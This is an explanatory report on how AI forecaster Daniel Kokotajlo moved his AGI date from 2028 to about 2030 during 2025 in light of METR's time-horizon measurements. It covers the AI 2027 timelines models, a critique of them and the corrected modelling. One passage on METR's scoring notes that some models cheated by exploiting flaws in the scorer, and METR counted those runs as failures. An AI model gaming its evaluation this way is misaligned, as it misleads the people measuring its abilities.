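# How Daniel Kokotajlo used METR's time-horizon trend to revise his AGI timelines in 2025

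## What METR measured, and what Kokotajlo expected before it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. The most discussed level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters cannot measure the distance to AGI directly, so they rely on proxies such as computing power and test scores, and on a good deal of intuition.

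Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year guess at the next five years. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". In April 2025 Kokotajlo was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. Over the rest of that year he moved his own date for AGI from 2028 to about 2030, and he came to treat METR's time-horizon graph as the best single piece of evidence on when AI would automate coding.

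The graph comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do with little human help. It shows the length of the software tasks the best models can complete, and how fast that length has grown.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

An ordinary benchmark stops distinguishing between models within a few years, as they go from failing nearly all of it to solving nearly all of it. To compare models from 2019 and 2025 on a single scale, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

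METR began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person one to 30 seconds, and one example is picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take from one minute to around 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the solver works out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, then writes a script to do the conversion. The last seven come from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and each takes an expert about eight hours.

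METR then timed people with relevant expertise as they attempted the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Where METR had no usable timing, it estimated the length.

The models attempted the same tasks. Each ran inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds back the results of its actions, and an automatic scorer decided whether it had succeeded. For every model METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, one can write the predicted chance of success as

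p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, whatever the value of β. For the 80% horizon one sets *p* to 0.8 and solves for *t*, which gives h / 4^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the strongest model in the study. Its 50% horizon was around 50 minutes according to the paper's abstract (59 minutes in the detailed results), and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The 59-minute figure gives a β close to 1, so the fitted curve implies success rates of roughly 94% on a four-minute task, 20% on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour task. The raw results were somewhat more lopsided. METR's announcement of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that current models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks under four minutes and less than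 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

A one-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human about an hour, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, which have used a larger task suite since 2026. The 50% success rate that defines a 50% horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. When METR tested a later model, GPT-5, on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

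METR measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, even though some very short problems defeat almost everyone. David Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, explained the choice to Filan in *47*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said models could already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can solve, yet failed at errands with several steps. By timing people who already have the expertise, METR tried to set knowledge aside and get closer to measuring something like the number of actions a task requires. Rein cautioned that this is an open area. The choice mattered a great deal to Kokotajlo because the ability to keep working through many steps was exactly what he thought AI lacked.

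### The trend and METR's own extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points fall close to a straight line from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which means the horizon grew roughly exponentially. It doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. The 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter and grew at a similar rate.

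For models released from 2024 onwards, the doubling time was about three and a half months, half the long-run figure. That estimate rests on only six models, and Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in it. They suggested that growth might have sped up because AI companies had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to take long sequences of actions, rewarding them for the final outcome. This training could keep growth fast or produce only a one-time gain that fades once the easy improvements are gone. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of real software fixes, the doubling time was even shorter, at under three months. METR suspected that this was partly an artefact, because the human time estimates in that collection were probably too low for the easiest tasks.

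The choice between the two rates matters because the date in the paper's extrapolation is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the measured horizon. The paper extrapolated to a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short. At the paper's illustrative rate of 218 days per doubling, closing that gap would take 4.8 years. If METR had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, the date would slip by only 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by another 4.8 years.

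Using the long-run trend, METR projected that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031 (an 80% interval), with a central estimate of late 2029. If the trend since 2024 continued instead, there was a 50% chance of this happening in 2027 or early 2028. The 80% interval accounts for noise in the data and some choices of method, but not for what the researchers considered their two largest uncertainties, which were whether the growth rate would change and whether tidy, automatically scored tasks resemble real work.

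There is also reason to expect the straight line to bend upward. An AI that could do everything human experts do, at any length, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, growth must at some point have become superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The paper makes this point but does not model the bend. Linear and hyperbolic curves (a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a fixed date) fitted the data badly, and with 11 frontier models the researchers thought more flexible curves would mostly fit noise. The data up to 2025 therefore favoured an exponential, and they did not show when the steeper growth that the measure's definition implies on the way to AGI would begin.

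### Median and mode

Kokotajlo's forecast spreads probability over many years, and two summaries of it are easy to confuse. The median is the date by which he gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived, and the mode is the year in which he thinks it is most likely to arrive.

The mode and median of an AGI forecast usually differ, because AGI could arrive decades from now but not much earlier than the present. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 45% thinly over all later years and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster could write a scenario set in 2027, call it the most likely year, and still think AGI will probably not arrive by the end of that year.

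When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had already slipped to 2028, though 2027 remained his mode, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. Newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, an error that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* set out to correct. That post also contains the fullest record of his medians.

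### Kokotajlo's dates before the graph

The early entries in that record are rough. The project inferred those for 2018 and early 2020 from probabilities that Kokotajlo submitted to Metaculus, a forecasting website, and two others refer to events that are similar to AGI but not the same.

| Date of forecast | Median | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
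| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance of the same by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Stated median for his AI timelines |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Median as the project records it |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Date when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 | 2027 | 50% chance of AGI within about three years |
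| January 2025 | 2027 | Stated median for AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Stated median for AGI |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved most between 2018 and the end of 2020, when the date came forward by about forty years, though the exact figure is doubtful because the milestone changed. From December 2022 the date stayed at 2027 for two years, through the release of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models.

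Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained the thinking behind that figure in *50*, a later AXRP episode (Filan, 2026). As Lifland remembered it, Kokotajlo felt in 2024 that models were already very good at most things apart from long-horizon agency, by which he meant work that takes many steps and requires noticing mistakes, correcting them and switching approach when stuck. He thought companies had not yet scaled up training on that skill very far, and that a few more orders of magnitude might be enough. Kokotajlo also argued that any benchmark one could extrapolate would be saturated by the end of 2027, or perhaps even 2026.

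That second argument is weaker than it looks, because top scores on every available test by 2027 could mean either that AI is close to AGI or that the tests are too easy to show how far away it is.

Kokotajlo was moved by an argument that Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic were working on, called benchmarks and gaps, which accounted for the second possibility. In the version they published that April, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), they first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, which they defined as roughly matching the best human on its tasks. Extending the trend in top scores pointed to 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack compared with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, far faster and more cheaply. For instance, it might fail on very large codebases, need unit tests to check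 its work, or cost too much to run in large numbers. They estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace and added up the months. Lifland's median was six months for learning to work without ready-made feedback and about seven for cost and speed. The two forecasters acknowledged that most of these estimates were informed guesses, but even modest guesses implied a delay between saturating the benchmark and automating an engineer's work.

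In February 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his median was now 2028, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him. He added that it had probably convinced him because events "like the pretraining slowdown" had already shaped his intuitions. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. By late 2024 many people in the field had the impression that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than they had hoped. Early versions of the team's timelines model had moved Lifland's median earlier, from 2035 to 2032, so the modelling did not always lead to later dates.

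METR published its paper on 19 March 2025, some weeks after Kokotajlo had announced the change, so the published time-horizon trend cannot have prompted this first delay. He also did not list the trend among his reasons. However, RE-Bench was METR's own benchmark, and METR thanked Lifland in the March paper for substantial feedback on drafts, so some of its findings may have reached the group early.

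If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in late 2029, and AGI requires much more than completing month-long software tasks half the time. Kokotajlo's new median of 2028 therefore made sense only if the faster trend since 2024 continued, or if growth was about to become superexponential.

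## April to July 2025: the trend enters the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo said METR's graph "wasn't causally relevant" to the timelines in *AI 2027*, because he and his co-authors had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published it. He was replying to a reader who asked in spring 2025 why the scenario's version of the graph had an accelerating curve, when a plain exponential would put the scenario's events years later.

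In a comment on METR's announcement, Kokotajlo still called the graph "probably the most important single piece of evidence about AGI timelines right now". He predicted superexponential growth, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less calendar time than the last, and said that he and Eli Lifland had done quick calculations on that assumption and got AGI in 2028. He had moved his median to 2028 the month before, so this reading of the graph agreed with his existing forecast.

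### The time-horizon-extension model

Lifland and Jurkovic formally brought the trend into the AI 2027 forecast through their *Timelines Forecast*. It contained a model called benchmarks and gaps and a simpler one called time-horizon extension, which extrapolates METR's trend until AI reaches the level of a superhuman coder (SC). They defined this level as the point at which a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

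The model's main inputs are listed below. Ranges are 80% intervals, and task lengths are in working time, where a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon required for SC | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
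| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is subexponential | 10% | 10% |
| Time added for cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Time subtracted for unreleased models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon. Its doubling time is a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the shorter, less certain figures for the period since 2024. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case, 10% more.

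The two forecasters disagreed most about the horizon an SC would need. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably automate the company's coding. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed did not know the code. On issues from METR's own repositories, people new to the code took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers. An AI might therefore need a measured horizon of ten years to manage six months of real work. Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, since they often failed or gave up on longer tasks. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could already do much of AI research with a little human help.

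The model then makes two adjustments to turn a date for the required horizon into a date for SC. Lifland estimated that getting from human cost and speed to the SC standard would take about seven months, which he roughly halved because AI agents were already cheaper and faster than people on METR's tasks. The model also subtracts a little time because companies may have better models in-house than METR can test.

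Finally, the model assumes that AI will gradually speed up AI research on the way to an SC. Lifland guessed that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times. So even in the "exponential" case, each doubling of the time horizon takes less calendar time than the one before.

A simulation drew values from these ranges thousands of times and recorded when SC arrived in each run. In April 2025 Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2033.

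Lifland put much more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model, where his median was December 2028, than on the time-horizon model. His overall median for SC was 2030, after allowing for factors that neither model covered. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own estimates into the benchmarks-and-gaps model and got a combined median of January 2032, so its result depended heavily on whose estimates were used.

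### How much depends on the curve

A simplified calculation illustrates the effect of the choice of curve. It starts in March 2025, uses single values where the model uses ranges, and omits the model's adjustments for cost, speed, unreleased models and AI-assisted research.

Going from 15 minutes to one working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 0.25), or about 9.4 doublings. Going to Lifland's ten years takes about 16.3. If every doubling takes the same time, one multiplies. If the first takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the one before, then *n* doublings take

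T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. With *T* at 4.5 and *r* at 0.9, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6.

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months each | September 2030 | September 2034 |
| 4.5 months each | September 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | July 2027 | April 2028 |

On the last curve, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so AI would pass every finite horizon, even a million years, by December 2028. The date also depends much less on the horizon required. Raising the requirement from one month to ten years delays the date by two and a half years if doublings stay at 4.5 months, but by only about nine months if they keep shrinking. This helps to explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could differ about 80-fold on the horizon required and still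 both arrive at 2027.

On 7 May Lifland revised the model, using suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. Lifland's median for SC under time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to February 2029, with an 80% interval from April 2026 to 2052. About 13 months of that 18-month delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, and another five came from changing when superexponential growth begins. In the April version, growth was either superexponential from the start or never became so. In the May version, it was superexponential from the start in only a quarter of runs, and became more likely to be so as the horizon lengthened. None of the listed changes was a response to a new model's time horizon.

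### The case for superexponential growth

METR's data were not enough to determine which curve was right, so the argument for the steepest one was mainly conceptual. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gave the fullest version of that argument in spring 2025. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, lists the post in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* as one he wrote or helped to write.

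The post starts from the observation that people do not seem to have a time horizon in the way that AI models do. A good programmer can write long programs as well as short ones, and a poor programmer struggles with both. People handle a long project by breaking it into smaller goals, remembering what they have done, and changing the plan when something fails. Someone who builds a company over twenty years works on one stage at a time and learns new skills as needed. AI models are worse at this partly because companies train them mostly on very short tasks, which are easy to grade and, unlike founding a company, easy to repeat billions of times.

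If AI acquires these general skills, making tasks longer should add less and less difficulty. The post suggests that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both steps multiply task length by roughly the same factor.

Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in his comment on METR's announcement. He imagined listing every skill that people have and AI lacks, in order of the task length at which it begins to matter. Many skills begin to matter between six minutes and an hour, but few between one day and ten. If AI gains the missing skills at a steady rate, its horizon will therefore grow faster and faster. He also found it absurd that an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would need four more doublings, taking perhaps two years, before it could do 160-year tasks.

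Other commenters questioned the steady rate. Examples of long tasks are scarce and expensive to train on, so the later skills might take longer to learn even if there are fewer of them. Skills also come in degrees, so an AI might improve smoothly at all of them without ever completing a list of skills to learn.

Kokotajlo's second argument, also made in METR's paper, was that AGI would have an infinite horizon. When a commenter pressed him, he conceded that this depends on how the horizon is defined. It must become infinite when AI overtakes people if it measures whether AI does as well as they do. But METR's horizon measures only whether AI succeeds at all, so it could in principle grow smoothly for a billion years. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the same problem in a footnote.

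Another commenter noticed that the infinite-horizon argument is no reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who thought AGI required only a finite horizon, and then learned that it required an infinite one, should if anything expect AGI later. Of the two arguments, only the one about skills is a reason to expect growth to steepen within the next few years.

Even then, the steepening might appear late on METR's graph. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that the argument concerns real projects, which are very different from METR's tasks. By the time AI can do a real week-long project, its measured horizon might be several months. METR (2026) later called the infinite-horizon argument good, but warned that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this. That warning concerned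 the model that replaced this one in December 2025, but it applies equally to the fixed 10% of the April version.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the *Timelines Forecast* and its code. Lifland replied within days in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project later published a fuller answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives the team's views as of early December.

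titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. Its infinite point depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, and not at all on how capable AI is at the start. One could begin with a horizon of a nanosecond and the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months. A reader who reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date for SC was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The April model also treated the 10% as certain, with no range around it, despite its large effect on the result. Lifland had added a range in the May version, which went online in June.

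The project answered that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. This resolves the nanosecond example but does not show why the reduction should be 10%. Lifland later tested the figure against his own sense of how hard coding projects are. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 30%. The project said its function was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because it had no better function that was equally simple.

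titotal also showed how little the data constrain the choice. Two different accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fit METR's points almost equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not dispute this. The AI Futures Project wrote that it liked this part of the critique, and that its case for superexponential growth rested on the conceptual arguments more than on the recent speed-up in the data.

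Running the model backwards led to the most consequential discovery. The model implied that AI research was going 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug in how the code raised the speed-up from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 at SC. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5), which gives a speed-up of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the April model's median for SC about nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, which the project attributed largely to luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

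The critique was also right about the publicised graph. The *AI 2027* website showed METR's results with a curve on which each doubling supposedly got 15% easier, and Kokotajlo and Alexander shared versions of it when new results came out. The timelines model had not produced that curve, and used 10% rather than 15%. The original graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. The project later found another bug in the code, which had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

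The AI 2027 team apologised but maintained that the error had understated its case. The published curve was higher during 2025 than the model's central path to SC in March 2027, so new models had to perform better to match it. This is a fair point about the direction of the error, but readers who took the curve for the model's forecast were still misled.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped one argument for superexponential growth, which relied on a shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, and accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The corrections from titotal, Johnson and the project itself moved Lifland's median under time-horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

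Both still held the main conclusion that a superhuman coder (SC) by 2027 was a serious possibility. They defended using judgement where data are lacking, arguing that the alternative to a rough model is intuition alone. By December the project team thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

titotal's demand for strong empirical support would rule out nearly any forecast of AGI, and a 30% chance is still a serious one. But mistakes and modelling choices had moved the median by more than two years, which is about as far as Kokotajlo's own forecast would move in the whole of 2025. A reader could not have treated August 2027 as something that followed from METR's trend.

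The effect on Kokotajlo is harder to trace. He had not yet studied the revised model in depth when the June reply appeared. According to that reply, the critique would not significantly move Kokotajlo's and Lifland's overall medians, but Lifland later added a note that it plausibly would. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections.

### Kokotajlo's test

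In April, METR measured two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and their horizons were above the seven-month trend. Kokotajlo wrote on Twitter that it was "still way too early to call", but that the new data seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction. The AI Futures Project later described the results as minor evidence, mostly of a shorter doubling time rather than of doublings that kept getting shorter.

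That spring, Kokotajlo was asked whether the new results had changed his median of 2028. He said he would wait to see how the summer went before updating. If the trend was already accelerating, he wrote, that would be clear by then, and his timelines would shorten.

The models released in summer 2025 could help show whether the faster growth since 2024 was continuing, but not whether growth was superexponential. Starting from 15 minutes in mid-March, an 80% time horizon would reach about 25 minutes by mid-August if it doubled every seven months, and about 32 minutes if it doubled every 4.5 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon in mid-August would be less than a minute longer than with constant 4.5-month doublings.

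## August to December 2025: new results and a later date

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, and METR estimated its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. That matched the length implied by the seven-month trend, so it did not show the acceleration Kokotajlo was watching for. But growth was faster at a 50% success rate, where GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet less than six months earlier. That is a doubling about every four and a half months.

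That month Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to about the end of 2029, and by November he was saying 2030. His date moved later even though the 50% horizon was growing faster than METR's long-run trend, because he had expected even faster growth.

### The results from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5

Between April and December, five models in turn had the longest 50% horizon METR had published. These estimates use METR's original 170 tasks.

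| Model | Release in 2025 | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min |
| Grok 4 | July | 1 h 49 min (48 min to 3 h 55 min) | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | August | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 27 min |

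METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models in similar ways. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable than either model's figure alone.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 20 hours because only 14 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, too few to show at what task length the model stops succeeding. METR said it would be surprised if the true figure were that high. In January 2026, METR used this result as its example of how imprecise the measure is.

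METR counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Counting those runs as successes would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Dropping seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, though GPT-5's horizon would have risen by the same proportion. METR called the 2-hour-42-minute estimate an on-trend improvement, between the predictions of the seven-month trend and the faster recent trend.

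Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. In the logistic curve METR fits, β is about 0.8 for GPT-5 and about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, which means Claude Opus 4.5's success rate declines more gradually as tasks get longer. By one reader's count, the model succeeded on only a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, many of them in cybersecurity, but on about half of those that take four to 16 hours.

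### Why the date moved later

Kokotajlo's median of 2028 required growth closer to the steep curve in the AI 2027 forecast, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table below compares that curve and two slower ones with METR's measurements. All three curves start from a time horizon of 15 minutes in mid-March 2025 and leave out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| 80% horizon | Mid-August 2025 | End of November 2025 |
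|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 25 min | 35 min |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 32 min | 56 min |
| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 33 min | 59 min |
| Measured | 25 min (GPT-5) | 30 min (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) |

By the end of November the steep curve had reached about an hour, twice the measured figure. The 80% horizon had taken almost nine months to double.

The graph on the AI 2027 website made the shortfall look much worse. One reader estimated that its curve showed about four hours for the end of 2025, eight times the measured horizon. A member of the team replied that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the forecasting model's central path, which was lower than the curve on the graph.

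Someone who gives steep growth a substantial probability should move their date later when growth turns out to be fast but less steep. The size of the move should depend on how reliable the measurements are. The August gap, 25 minutes against 33, was weak evidence because METR's interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. The November gap was larger, but it also depended on the tasks.

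In January 2026 METR switched to a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% on the new suite, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an upper limit of about 12 hours. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

On the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon dropped to 10 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's rose to 42, a difference of about two doublings between models released nine months apart. If the steep curve starts from 10 minutes instead of 15, it reaches 40 minutes by the end of November, so the 80% horizon had kept up with the AI 2027 growth rate after all. Kokotajlo did not have these figures when he revised his forecast in August or when he reviewed it in December.

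### Greenblatt's analysis and the posts on X

In August Kokotajlo wrote on X that he had discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He recommended Greenblatt's new analysis, said he "directionally" agreed with it, and put his own median at about the end of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project.

Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. That could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, he predicted that its horizon would be slightly less than twice o3's, but it was about one and a half times o3's.

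Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the long run. However, o3 might have been a single jump, with growth since then closer to the historical rate. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

He then asked when AI would complete one-month tasks 80% of the time, the point at which he thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. Going from 25 minutes to 167 working hours takes about 8.6 doublings, or four years at 170 days each. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require an average doubling time of 96 days, which Greenblatt considered about 25% likely.

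An AI with a one-month horizon on benchmark tasks might still be far from doing all of a research engineer's work. Greenblatt's median estimate for closing that gap was around two years. Automating AI research as a whole, including choosing what to study, might then take another three months to a year and a half.

Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. Steady growth in 2025 made very short timelines less likely, but the 2033 figure fell less because that growth was also evidence against an early plateau and made him more confident that progress would stay fairly fast for years.

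Kokotajlo's median was at least three years earlier than Greenblatt's, even though AGI is, if anything, a later milestone than automated AI research. Greenblatt named two main disagreements. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance, and Greenblatt 10% or 15%, that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as Greenblatt expected before AI reached an 80% time horizon of one month. Greenblatt also expected a longer delay between reaching that horizon and automating research engineering.

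One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the company could build. The autumn results were mixed. If the 50% horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5's level, it would have been about three and a half hours in late November, and Claude Opus 4.5's was longer. At the same rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 39 minutes, but neither November model in the table reached that on the original tasks.

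There were reasons besides GPT-5 to lengthen timelines that summer. Lifland attributed his own move in July to the corrections to the timelines model and to "downlift", the possibility that AI tools slow programmers down. METR had found that early-2025 tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no gain in productivity. Kokotajlo did not publish a similar breakdown of his reasons, so it is unclear how much of his move to the end of 2029 was due to GPT-5.

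In November Kokotajlo wrote on X that "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". When people asked for a date, he now answered "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He added that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

The title *AI 2027* reflected an earlier forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The authors noted in a footnote on the front page that their medians were by then somewhat later.

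Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also released that November, was still below the time-horizon curve on the AI 2027 website. METR later measured its horizon on the new task suite at about four hours for a 50% success rate and 43 minutes for 80%, close to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results.

### The December model

At the end of December, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the model behind AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an automated coder (AC), an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. METR's trend is still central, but the new model does not extrapolate it directly over time.

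The model relates time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. The forecaster chooses the horizon an AC would need and how much easier each doubling is than the last, and the model calculates the effective compute required. It then estimates when the leading company will have that much, given its chips, its researchers and the help it gets from AI. Progress slows if chips, investment or recruits run short, and speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

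To forecast the time from an AC to AGI, the model also has to estimate how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. METR's tasks provide little evidence about that. A forecast for AGI therefore depends less on the time-horizon trend than a forecast for automated coding does.

To explain the change from the old time-horizon model, the project compared the two models using Lifland's estimates and the old milestone, the superhuman coder (SC). With superexponential growth and every input set to its median, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The five-year difference breaks down roughly as follows.

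| Change | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments require compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly horizon growth | 1 year |

The old model assumed that if AI made research twice as productive, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. The new model accounts for the fact that further improvements get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AI systems short of SC would speed up research. About half of that overestimate came from the interpolation bug that titotal's critique had helped to uncover, and the rest from an assumption the team now considered too optimistic.

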